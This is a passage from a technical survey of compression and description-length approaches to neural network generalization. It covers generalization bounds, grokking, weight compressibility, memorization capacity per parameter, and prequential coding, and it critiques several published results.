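LoRA was more accurate on all four datasets even though its bounds were vacuous, so selecting the model with the best bound can favor a less accurate one.

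The 80 bits do not include the starting model, which takes about 128 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. Including those bits would add more than 400,000 bits per example even on BeaverTails and make the bound useless. They can be left out because the starting model was fixed before the bound was computed and is part of the decoder. But the guarantee depends only on the complexity of the change, K(f | starting model), while K(f) may be billions of bits larger. The starting model already supplies most of the ability to recognise unsafe text.

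The proof works only if the starting model wasn't trained on the examples used for the bound, because that training would effectively tune the code to them. Training on similar data is allowed. The four datasets are public, and Lamb and colleagues say they know of no overlap with the starting models' training data, but they haven't ruled it out.

A simpler way to get a guarantee is to hold out examples and test the finished model on them. Lamb and colleagues found that this gave tighter bounds than compression once they held out around 10% of the two smallest datasets, or 1% of Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds differed by at most 0.03. The compression bound is most useful when labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside.

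### Counting functions instead of weights

The proof of the compression bound depends only on the mistakes a function makes, so all weight settings that compute the same function can share one codeword. L then becomes −log₂ P(f), where P(f) is the total probability of the weight settings that compute f, under a distribution fixed in advance. Degeneracy therefore also tightens the bound.

*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) applies this idea to quantized networks. In one example, a network has nine weights, each −1 or 1, and stores its intermediate results with either 4 or 8 bits. That makes 1,024 versions, so naming one takes 10 bits. Three versions make the same predictions on all 125 possible inputs, so naming their shared behaviour takes only log₂(1024/3) ≈ 8.4 bits.

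A large model has too many versions to list, so Eamaz and Soltanalian look for weights whose signs provably don't affect its predictions. A language model's last layer gives each possible next token a score, and the model predicts the token with the highest score. For a chosen set of weights in this layer, they calculate the most that flipping signs could lower the predicted token's score and raise another token's. If the sum of these two changes is smaller than the gap between the scores, for every other token and every input considered, no combination of flips can change a prediction. With k such weights, all 2ᵏ combinations of signs give the same predictions on those inputs, so the code length falls by k bits. In a version of GPT-2 whose last-layer weights are all −1 or 1, they found 50,623 weights whose signs could change freely without affecting the predictions on 23,735 passages.

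For complete language models with four layers, the gain was modest. In one run, the bound on the loss was 0.684 bits per token when the code listed the weights directly, 0.633 after ordinary compression and 0.602 after pooling equivalent versions. These bounds cover a fixed, finite collection of text passages from which the examples were drawn, so they don't apply to text in general. The pooling includes only versions that Eamaz and Soltanalian could prove equivalent, so the true number of equivalent versions may be much larger.

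### Is the original network covered?

All these bounds hold for the compressed network, on new data from the same distribution as the training data. If a safety judge starts scoring a different model's outputs, or if users start sending different kinds of prompts, the guarantee no longer applies.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that a bound for the compressed network tells us little about the original, because nothing limits how much the two networks differ. The original network's full weight file is also a code, but it is usually far too long to give a useful bound. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 25.6 million weights, which at 16 bits each take up about 320 bits per ImageNet training image.

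One reply is to use the compressed network instead of the original, as Lamb and colleagues intend for their judges. Another is to measure how often the two networks disagree, because the original's test error can't exceed the compressed network's test error plus the rate of disagreement. This measurement needs no labels, but it needs fresh inputs, because an original that has memorised the training set could agree with its compressed copy there and differ everywhere else. If the two disagree on 1% of 10,000 fresh inputs, the true rate is at most 2.2% with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. The same method extends a bound from a student network to the network it was trained to imitate.

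In the last layer of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights, Eamaz and Soltanalian selected 27,550 weights whose signs should be free to change. They then tested 8,192 new passages and put an upper bound of about 0.2% on the probability that any of the 2^27,550 sign patterns would change a required prediction on new text.

In a further reply, Zhou and colleagues treat such bounds mainly as evidence about which properties of networks matter for generalization. Held-out data is enough for anyone who only wants an accurate estimate of the test error.

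Than and Phan propose a bound that applies to the original network, without compression. They divide the input space into 200 regions and add a penalty to the training error that depends on how the training images are spread over those regions. With the simplest choice of regions, their bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks range from 40% to 56%. But the penalty doesn't depend on the network, so it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30.

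The theorem can't be right as stated. A lookup table that gives the correct label for every training image and "goldfish" for every other image has zero training error, so with these regions the theorem would limit its test error to 36.65%. But it would be wrong on about 99.9% of new images. One step of the proof holds the trained network fixed and then treats the training examples as fresh, independent draws. This is a mistake because the network depends on those examples.

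Held-out data give a tight bound on an unmodified network's error. If the network is tested once on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, its true error is at most about half a percentage point above the measured error, with 95% confidence. But this bound doesn't explain why the network generalizes.

### Tight bounds for complex functions and loose bounds for simple ones

The bound depends on the code length per example, so a tight bound doesn't mean the function has a short description. A language model with 7 billion weights at 4 bits each has a code length of 28 billion bits, which is 0.2 bits per token if the model was trained on 140 billion tokens. Finzi and colleagues' bound for such a model can be far better than guessing, even though the model's function may take gigabytes to describe.

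Conversely, a loose bound doesn't show that the function is complex. A function with a 1,000-bit description is simple by almost any standard, but with only 100 training examples, those 1,000 bits add 1.9 to the error bound. The code may also be much longer than necessary, as when it lists weights that were generated from a short seed. For CIFAR-10, the bound fell from 100% to 58.2% between 2018 and 2022 because researchers found a better way to train and encode networks. Codes that describe the training process, such as prequential and requential codes, can sometimes be shorter still.

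Poor generalization, by contrast, does prove that a function is complex. For a network with no training errors, we can turn the sharper bound around to get

L ≥ n log₂( 1/(1−R) ),

apart from a few bits for the confidence level. This holds for any code fixed in advance, including the one that gives each function its shortest program. Consider a network that has memorised random labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. If new images also get random labels, its test error is 90%, so its function has a complexity of at least 50,000 · log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits, up to a constant. Counting the possible lists of labels gave the same number.

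Zhou and colleagues proved a related lower bound on the average information in a trained network, and found in experiments that networks that overfitted more needed more bits under a fixed compression method. The bound is very weak for networks that generalize well. If a network's test error on CIFAR-10 is one percentage point above its training error, the Hoeffding version of the bound implies only that its complexity is at least about 10 bits.

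## Does the compressed size of the weights track what a network has learned?

The compressed size of a network's weights can be far too large to give a useful bound and still work as a measurement, if it changes when the network learns something. Grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022, is a good test of this. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on most others. Much later in training, they suddenly got the others right too. Training accuracy is perfect both before and after this change, so it doesn't show whether a network has memorised the answers or learned a rule.

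In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tracked compressed size through such runs. They used the prime 113, so each task had 113² = 12,769 possible questions. They trained on 20% of the questions for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division, using transformers with one or two layers of roughly 200,000 weights each.

### Removing the noise before compressing

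Compressing the raw weights with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, gave almost the same size throughout training. The starting weights are random, and training adds more randomness through the order of the examples. Most digits of each weight come from this randomness and don't matter. If a weight is 0.0731946 and anything between 0.07 and 0.08 would work equally well, bzip2 still has to preserve every digit, because nothing in the file marks the last ones as irrelevant.

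DeMoss and colleagues therefore used the training loss to decide which details to discard:

1. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and a rounding step Δ.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each with a number (its singular value) that gives its size. Keep the largest components until their singular values make up at least a share τ of the total. A 512 × 128 matrix has 65,536 entries, but ten components take only about 6,400 numbers. If the components would take more numbers than the matrix, keep the matrix.
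3. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
4. Run the simplified network on the data. Reject it if the loss has changed by ε or more.
5. Compress the result with bzip2 and record its size.

A search program repeats this with other values of τ and Δ, using the earlier results to choose them, and keeps the smallest file. With ε = 1, the files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with simple compression.

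With regularization, meaning extra terms or noise in training that limit the weights, the compressed size rose while the networks memorized the training examples and fell when they generalized. Without regularization, the size rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalized. DeMoss and colleagues tried weight decay alone and a stronger recipe that also added noise to the weights and penalized matrices with many sizeable components. The stronger recipe gave the smallest compressed sizes. Changing ε shifted the curves but preserved their shape.

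The choice of compressor mattered more. Rounding without step 2 gave files about twice as large, and their sizes didn't show the rise and fall in the networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction.

### Is the function simpler after grokking?

A network that has only memorized its training data almost certainly computes a complex function. Suppose a network answers only the 2,554 multiplication questions in its training set correctly, apart from lucky guesses on others. Anyone with a program for its function can run it on all 12,769 questions, check the answers and recover most of the information about which questions were in the training set. If a physical random process chose the training questions, the function's complexity is at least about 8,600 bits, minus a constant. After grokking, one line of code describes the network's function.

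But an ideal compressor wouldn't show the peak. DeMoss and colleagues define the size they want to estimate as the lowest complexity of any weights with nearly the same loss. On the training data, a network that has learned the rule has nearly the same loss as one that has memorised the answers, so an ideal compressor could substitute the first for the second, and the compressed size would already be small during memorisation. The actual procedure finds a peak because it only simplifies the weights it starts from, and rounding weights that store memorised answers doesn't make them compute multiplication.

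The absolute sizes are a poor guide to the function. A one-layer network takes about 800 kB at 32 bits per weight, so compressing it by a factor of 30 to 40 leaves roughly 20 to 27 kB. A plain table of the 2,554 training answers would take 2.2 kB. None of the compressed networks gave a non-vacuous generalization bound. For error rates, such a bound would require a file smaller than about 0.9 kB.

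### Language models become harder to compress

In the Pythia language models, compressed size kept rising as the models improved. Urdshals and colleagues studied models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They limited the weights to a range from −m to m, rounded them to evenly spaced values, and chose m to minimize the damage. They measured compressibility by the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 nats. They chose this tolerance because the loss began to rise steeply around there. The tolerance is generous, since an extra 0.5 nats is like choosing among 65% more equally likely tokens.

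For each model, the number of values needed grew linearly with the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) over a large part of training. The linear fits, which excluded some of the saved models, had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The correlation between the number of values and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is weaker evidence than it looks, because both increase during training and any two quantities that grow steadily over time will be correlated. Plotting the number of values against the training step gives much the same curves as plotting it against the LLC. Comparing models at the same stage of training but with different LLCs would be a better test.

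The magnitudes don't match either. For a model with d weights, Urdshals and colleagues' formula predicts (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. Their LLC estimates are in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. With λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.00000007 bits per weight, whereas storing each weight as one of just two values takes one bit. They acknowledge that these estimates are unrealistic for large networks.

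Other ways of damaging the weights gave mixed results:

- Replacing matrices in selected layers with fewer components became harder as the LLC rose, except in the 6.9-billion-weight model, where the trend levelled off late in training.
- Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. With equally large noise on all weights, the pattern was less clear, probably because the weights themselves change in size during training.
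- Removing attention heads at random and retraining gave such erratic losses that Urdshals and colleagues didn't compare them with the LLC.

The contrast with grokking makes sense because modular multiplication is a single rule, and once a network has learned it, the memorised answers are unnecessary. Text contains so many facts and patterns that a model can keep learning useful information throughout training. A larger compressed size may mean that a network has memorised more or learned more rules, and the size alone doesn't show which.

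### Looking for patterns in the weight string

Weights could also follow a rule that bzip2 can't detect, as the digits of π do. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) uses the Block Decomposition Method (BDM) to look for such regularities. BDM relies on a table that other researchers made by running huge numbers of tiny programs and counting how often each small block of bits came out. Blocks that came out often get a low complexity. BDM cuts a matrix of zeros and ones into 4 × 4 blocks, adds up the table values of the distinct blocks, and adds log₂ n for each one that occurs n times.

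The block decomposition method (BDM) leaves out where the blocks go, so its result is not the length of any actual description of the matrix. Suppose a matrix consists of 1,000 blocks, half of one kind and half of another, in random order. Listing the order takes about 995 bits, but BDM adds only 2 log₂ 500 ≈ 18 bits to the table values for the two kinds of block. BDM can therefore be far below the true complexity, whereas the size of a compressed file plus its decompressor can never be below it.

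Sakabe and colleagues trained networks whose weights could take only two values on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, with 200 runs for each of five network sizes. BDM fell with the training loss. In the smallest networks, its correlation with the loss was 0.72–0.81, compared with 0.45–0.53 for entropy, which depends only on how often each block occurs. In the largest networks, the correlation was 0.91 for BDM and 0.85–0.87 for entropy.

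Entropy may do badly in the smallest networks because they have so few blocks. Their first weight matrix has 50, each of which can take any of 65,536 patterns. If the blocks are random, all 50 differ about 98% of the time, and the entropy is then at its maximum regardless of which patterns they have.

Sakabe and colleagues also trained networks on random inputs with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. BDM still correlated with the loss (0.72–0.77), but entropy correlated slightly more strongly (0.76–0.80). They take the disappearance of BDM's advantage over entropy as a sign that BDM responds to real structure. But BDM fell in both experiments, so a falling value doesn't show whether a network is learning a rule or memorising.

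For larger networks, BDM changes little during training. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared BDM before and after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The ratio was 0.96 for a simple network with five hidden layers, 0.90 for a small ResNet and 1.00 for Tiny-ViT, an image transformer. A large network contains so many blocks that nearly every possible pattern occurs, so the sum of the table values stays almost constant.

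Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also forced the weights to repeat. After each training step, their method picks k blocks of s weights, called motifs, and replaces every block in the network with the most similar motif. One motif is all zeros and the others are a random sample of the current blocks. A file then needs only the motifs and one motif number per block. With q bits per weight and m blocks, that is

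ksq + m⌈log₂ k⌉ bits.

A million 32-bit weights, grouped in pairs and encoded with 25,000 motifs, take 9.1 million bits instead of 32 million. The table shows three ways of training Tiny-ViT.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Reduction in code length | BDM after / before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit weights | 86.6% | none | 1.00 |
| Motifs of two weights, k = 5% of blocks | 87.0% | 3-fold | 1.00 |
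| Quantized to 4 bits | 86.9% | 8-fold | 0.97 |

The accuracies are almost equal, although the code lengths differ by a factor of eight. The code length therefore mainly reflects how the engineers constrained the weights. BDM barely changes even with an eightfold reduction, and simple quantization compresses the weights more than the motifs do.

### Making code length part of the training objective

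In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether penalizing code length preserves an exact rule. One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's, which requires counting. They started with networks that already gave the exact probabilities and searched for others that scored better under various penalties, including L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2, or weight decay (the sum of their squares).

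The MDL penalty encodes the network's structure and writes each weight as a fraction. It assigns a short code to 0.1, which is 1/10, and a longer one to 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000. By contrast, the L2 penalty is 20 times as large for 0.1 as for 0.02234. A small weight can still carry a lot of information in its digits, which L1 and L2 do not limit.

The length of a fraction's code jumps as the weight changes, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Abudy and colleagues used an evolutionary search that made random changes to a population of networks and kept the better ones. The table gives the results for the counting task. The last column shows how far the loss on a nearly exhaustive test set was above the theoretical optimum.

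| Penalty | Network (bits) | Training data (bits) | Total (bits) | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact starting network | 139 | 1,532 | 1,671 | 0.0% |
| MDL | 139 | 1,529 | 1,668 | 0.1% |
| L1 | 460 | 1,498 | 1,958 | 0.2% |
| L2 | 600 | 1,515 | 2,115 | 11.4% |
| None, with a size limit | 430 | 1,488 | 1,918 | 13.0% |

The networks found with L1, L2 or no penalty saved at most 44 bits on the training data but used about 300 to 460 extra bits. They also gave some correct symbols zero probability, which makes the true loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced those zeros with a tiny positive number to get the figures in the table.

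MDL came closest to the optimal test loss on all six tasks, but it sometimes simplified the network too much. For nested parentheses and brackets, it cut the network from 579 to 327 bits, and the loss ended 2% above the optimum. When only the weights could change, it cut the network only to 490 bits and kept the optimal loss.

Abudy and colleagues also trained a version of the counting network with gradient descent. The code for its weights grew from 274 bits to 5,524 with no penalty, 5,854 with an L1 penalty and 5,610 with an L2 penalty, but the test loss stayed within 0.5% of the optimum. Nearly every small adjustment turns a simple fraction into one with many digits, so most of the 20-fold increase is probably unrelated to the function.

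Long strings contribute almost nothing to the test loss. A string with n = 50 has a probability of about 8 in a billion, so a network could miscount all such strings without noticeably increasing the loss. The networks tested are tiny, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of a language model.

### How many bits can a parameter store?

Researchers can measure the information in the function itself by training a network on random data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from 2,048 possibilities (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no rule can shorten such sequences on average. If a trained model's predictions make it possible to encode one of its training sequences in 100 bits, the model must have stored the other 604.

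Unless the data come from a short seed, the total over all sequences is also a lower bound on K(f), up to small terms, by the same argument as for random labels. Rearranging units or adding useless digits to the weights can't raise this total, because it depends only on the model's outputs.

Morris and colleagues increased the amount of training data until the amount of information the models stored stopped growing. The limit was about 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 0.3 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion weights could store 3.6 GB, while its 16-bit file takes 16 GB. The true limit could be higher, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

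Other experiments gave different numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this result with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers that had to learn random labels.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured a capacity of 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a small language model and 2.0 to 3.4 when they trained only LoRA adapters. Adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored about 50% more than adapters of nearly the same size on the attention layers. Stopping training after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 lowered the measured capacities by 14–34%. An adapter on a frozen random network stored 0.71 bits per parameter, but 3.23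 after Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that scaled the network's outputs. Capacity therefore depends on the architecture and the training procedure as well as the number of weights.

A network also needn't use all the capacity it has. Song and Ye trained transformers on half of all division problems modulo a prime. For the prime 113, memorising the answers takes about 43,000 bits, which they estimate requires 55,000 parameters. Many networks with enough capacity to do this generalised without any delay, instead of memorising first and generalising later.

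Song and Ye explain this by comparing how long a network takes to memorise the answers with how long it takes to learn the rule. They estimate that memorising takes about 12·e^(11.1f) passes through the data, where f is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. That is roughly 3,100 passes for f = 0.5 and 37 for f = 0.1. Smaller networks learn the rule faster than they can memorise the answers, while larger ones memorise first. The network size at which memorising and learning the rule take equally long correlates with the size at which grokking begins, though with a consistent offset.

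How a network learns a task also affects how much it stores. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, either by showing it the correct answers or by rewarding it when it generated a correct answer. At equal accuracy, the adapter that saw the answers stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. In another test, they planted random two-digit secrets in the training answers. The adapter trained on the answers stored 92% of the secret bits, while the one trained with rewards stored none, because it rarely generated a secret and so rarely got a reward for one.

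## Can a network be described by its seed, training data and training code?

Pruning, quantization and file compressors all start from the finished weights. But training is itself a program, and if it runs the same way every time, anyone who has the program and its inputs can regenerate the weights exactly. This recipe gives another upper bound:

K(w) ≤ K(training data) + K(training code) + length of the seed + O(1).

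The proof works by combining the training code, the seed and the shortest program that prints the data into one program, and running it. The training code includes the architecture, the learning rate and the stopping rule. The number of weights hardly affects the program's length, because writing "a billion" takes only a few bits more than writing "a thousand".

The bound holds exactly only if the run can be repeated bit for bit. The examples must arrive in the same order, which a seeded shuffle guarantees, and the arithmetic must round in the same way. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting first gives 1. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, sometimes in an order that varies between runs, and a new version of a software library may also change the order. These rounding differences grow over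 thousands of training steps. A recipe can specify every rounding rule and still be short, but if the original run depended on unpredictable timing, the recipe also needs a log of the order of operations that resulted. Without the log, it usually produces a different network that performs about equally well.

### Ten images, self-play and random labels

Suppose we train a network with a billion 16-bit weights on ten images from CIFAR-10. Each image takes 3,072 bytes, so we can describe the network with about 31 kB of data plus the training code and seed. The weight file takes 2 GB, and would still take 125 MB if quantized to one bit per weight. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) uses a similar example to show what is wrong with compressing the weights directly. A huge model trained on a few data points must be highly compressible, but its weights typically have few zeros and its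 matrices don't reduce to a few simple components.

The training data may also come from a short program. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the weights take up megabytes. If the training run is repeatable, the rules, the algorithm and a seed completely describe those weights.

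For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels, the seed, training data and training code give nearly the shortest possible description. Someone who already has the images needs only the code, the seed and the 50,000 labels, which take 166,096 bits, or about 21 kB. If the labels were drawn uniformly at random, the earlier counting argument gives a lower bound for the function of almost 166,096 bits, minus a constant. K(w | images) and K(f | images) both lie between these limits, so they differ by little more than the length of the training code. This is a rare case where the two complexities nearly agree for weights produced by ordinary training.

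The agreement depends on not counting the images as part of the description. The images take 154 MB uncompressed, whereas a network with a million 16-bit weights takes 2 MB. If the images have to be stored too, storing the weights instead takes less space.

### When the recipe contains too much

Weights that resist both pruning and quantization can still have low Kolmogorov complexity. A long description in terms of seed, training data and training code doesn't show that the weights or the function are complex.

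In the grokking experiments on multiplication, for example, specifying a physically random choice of training questions takes about 9,200 bits. If physical noise also sets the 200,000 starting weights, specifying them at 32 bits each takes about 6.4 million more. After grokking, the function can be described in one line, without specifying the training questions or the starting weights.

For language models, the seed, training data and training code together are often longer than the weight file. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. If it was trained on 140 billion tokens and the best available compressor reduces them to 2.9 bits per token, the compressed data alone take about 50 GB.

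### Sending the labels while the network learns

The bound requires compressed training data, and the network can do the compressing. Prequential coding, based on an approach to statistics that Philip Dawid set out in 1984, works as follows for a sender who has inputs and labels and a receiver who has only the inputs:

1. They agree on the architecture, the seed and the training procedure, and divide the data into blocks.
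2. The sender transmits the first block of labels with a code that treats all classes as equally likely.
3. Both train the network on this block. Because the procedure is repeatable, they get identical weights.
4. The sender encodes the next block with the network's predictions. A label to which the network gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 6.6 bits for p = 0.01. The receiver has the same network and can decode them.
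5. Both train on all the labels sent so far, then go on to the next block.

Here is an invented example with 8,000 photographs in ten classes.

| Photographs in block | Network trained on | Bits per label | Bits for block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | nothing | 3.32 | 1,661 |
| 500 | first 500 | 2.4 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | first 1,000 | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| 2,000 | first 2,000 | 1.0 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 | first 4,000 | 0.6 | 2,400 |

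The total is 8,861 bits, a third of the 26,575 that the labels would take without a network. Both sides then train on all 8,000 photographs and get the same final weights, without the sender transmitting any of them. Given the photographs, K(w) is therefore at most 8,861 bits plus the lengths of the training code and the seed, whatever the network's size.

### How short is the code on real data?

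Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared this code with the alternatives on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of bits needed to send the training labels, including the description of the model. For the codes marked "over", the figure covers only the weights, so the total is higher.

| Code | MNIST (bits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (bits) | Test accuracy |
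|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally likely | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8.6 million | 98.4% | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Training in a random subspace | over 9,280 | 90% | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Noisy weights (variational code) | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

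The variational code is Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weight scheme, with training that directly minimizes the code length. (Elsewhere, the same paper gives its length on MNIST as 24,100 bits.) The prequential code is about a fifth as long on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10, even though ordinary training isn't designed to minimize its length.

This surprised Blier and Ollivier, because classical theory predicts that the two kinds of code have nearly the same length on large datasets. The theory assumes that each function has only one setting of the weights, which is false for neural networks. They suggest that the optimization may have failed, that independent noise on each weight may describe the good settings poorly, or that even the ideal noisy-weight code may be long. The comparison is also between different networks, since the best variational results came from small ones and the best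 prequential result on CIFAR-10 came from a 13-layer convolutional network trained with altered copies of the images.

Large networks use many bits at the start of the message. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted worse than random guessing until it had about 1,000 examples, and the total code length fell below that of guessing only after 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced the total to 34,600 bits by letting the sender choose the best of several models for each block. Choosing only how long to train a single network worked almost as well, at 34,900 bits.

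In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) got shorter codes by training continuously and mixing in old examples, instead of retraining from scratch at every block. They also adjusted the network's confidence after each batch. Their best results were about 31,900 bits for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for MNIST. For ImageNet, they needed 2.8 million bits, a little over 2 bits per label compared with 10 for random guessing. Normalizing each layer's weights during training was enough to cut one CIFAR-10 code from 46,700 to 38,100 bits.

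Better training therefore shortens the code, so the code's length partly measures how fast a network learns. Bornschein and colleagues showed this with images that overlaid three handwritten digits, one each in red, green and blue, where the label was always the red digit. With 100,000 examples, networks that saw one, two or all three colours did almost equally well on new images. But encoding the labels took about 430 more bits with the networks that saw extra colours, mostly for the first 2,000 labels. The extra bits come from learning to ignore the other digits, and a description of the final function doesn't have to include them.

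### Can we subtract the cost of the data?

A prequential code transmits the training labels or text exactly, so its length includes the bits needed to encode whatever is unpredictable in them. For data from a fixed source, Qiu and colleagues split the expected length into the entropy of the data, which even a perfect predictor would need to encode them, and the sum of the KL divergences between the true distribution and the network's predictions at each step. If the data are a million fair coin tosses, the code takes at least a million bits on average, although there is nothing to learn.

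For language models, most of the prequential code's length comes from the entropy of the data. Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens of text or images, and the prequential code was longer than the 400 MB file of 32-bit weights. This happens whenever the code averages more than 1.6 bits per token.

A common remedy is to subtract the number of bits it takes to encode the same data with the final network. If the final network in the photograph example can encode all 8,000 labels in 400 bits, the estimate for the model is 8,861 − 400 = 8,461 bits. When each example appears only once in training, this estimate is roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. The symmetry of information justifies the subtraction. Up to small terms, K(data and w) equals K(w) plus K(data | w), so subtracting K(data | w) should leave K(w).

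The remaining 8,461 bits are not a code length, because the receiver needs every label to repeat the training and so can't rebuild the network from them. The result is also not an upper bound on K(w), because it is the difference between two upper bounds. For example, suppose the true complexities are 8,000 bits for the labels and weights together and 100 bits for the labels given the weights, which makes K(w) about 7,900. If the two codes take 8,861 and 2,000 bits, the subtraction gives only 6,861. Finzi and colleagues add that even if a program of the estimated length exists, it may take far longer to run than the original training.

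The estimate can also be much too high, for example when a short program generates the data. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Each model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, and under rule 30 they made no progress, so both estimates were low. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and the estimate was high. But if a seeded generator produces the starting rows, all three recipes have almost the same length, and K(w) is small each time.

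The subtraction measures something closer to how much a network of limited power can learn from the data, and it can be useful for rough comparisons. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) applied it to synthetic training data from 26 short programs. Groups of programs written by language models scored higher on average than hand-written ones. The ranking was less reliable within a single search for better programs. In two of three searches, an intermediate program scored higher than the final one, although training on the final one gave better predictions of real text.

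Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used prequential estimates of model complexity to predict which clues a network would rely on. The task was to tell small digits from large ones in images that also contained a misleading colour and a watermark. A network that uses only the colour is less accurate but simple, so it should give the shortest two-part code when data are scarce. As the training data grew, the trained networks switched clues in the order that the code lengths predicted.

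### Does the regret bound the description length?

Yang and colleagues tried to put the subtraction on a firmer footing. They call the difference the prequential regret,

R = L_preq − L̂,

where L_preq is the length of the prequential code and L̂ is the final network's loss on all the training labels, in bits. They then imagine keeping the training inputs X fixed, drawing new labels from the true distribution and training again. This gives a probability T(w | X) for each possible setting of the final weights. For deterministic training, the theorem is

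E[R] ≥ E[−log₂ T(w | X)].

The right side is the average length of the best code for the weights when sender and receiver both know T. When training involves random choices, the bits-back argument reduces this length by the number of bits the receiver can recover.

The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least the probability T(labels | X, w), which is how likely those labels are once we know the final weights. By Bayes' rule, this probability is P(labels | X)/T(w | X) for deterministic training, where P is the true distribution. Replacing the network's probability by this smaller quantity shows that R is at least

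−log₂ T(w | X) + log₂ ( P(labels | X) / p_preq(labels | X) ),

where p_preq is the probability that corresponds to the prequential code. On average, the second term is a KL divergence, which can't be negative.

Yang and colleagues expect the assumption to hold when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly and many different lists of labels produce the same weights. The second condition is doubtful, because changing a single label usually changes at least the last digits of some weights. If every list produces different weights, the labels can be determined from the weights with certainty, and the assumption holds only if the training loss is exactly zero.

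A simpler argument gives a slightly weaker bound without the assumption. Since the inputs and labels determine the weights, the weights can't have more entropy than the labels, and no code can send the labels in fewer bits on average than their entropy. The expected regret is therefore at least the theorem's bound minus the expected training loss, which is small for networks that fit their data well.

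The larger problem is that T depends on the true distribution of the labels, so one would have to know that distribution to build this code for the weights. If the images determine their labels, only one list of labels is possible, so T(w | X) = 1 and the weights take zero bits. The theorem then implies only that the average regret is at least zero. It gives no bound on K(w), or on the length of any code one could write without already knowing the correct labels.

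Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error, but it is trivial because it allows every test answer to be wrong, even with zero regret. They take m + n labelled examples and split them at random into m for training and n for testing. The code for the weights depends on which inputs are in the training set, so the description must also specify the split, and each split gets a probability of one divided by the number of possible splits. Suppose a network labels every training example correctly and every test example wrongly. A random split puts all n mistakes into the test set with that same probability. The proof can exclude only events that are less likely than the description's probability, so it never excludes this one. For example, with two training and two test examples, there are six possible splits and both probabilities are 1/6. The version of the bound for training with random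 choices is trivial for the same reason.

The experiments are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay, each on 15,000 images sent in up to 40 growing blocks. They compared the regret per label with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training performance. Among networks above 85% training accuracy, the correlation was 0.92 whether the gap was measured in loss or error rate. An estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set correlated with the gap at only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error rate. The correlations for regret also exceeded 0.9 for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, although three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, which is impossible for a description length.

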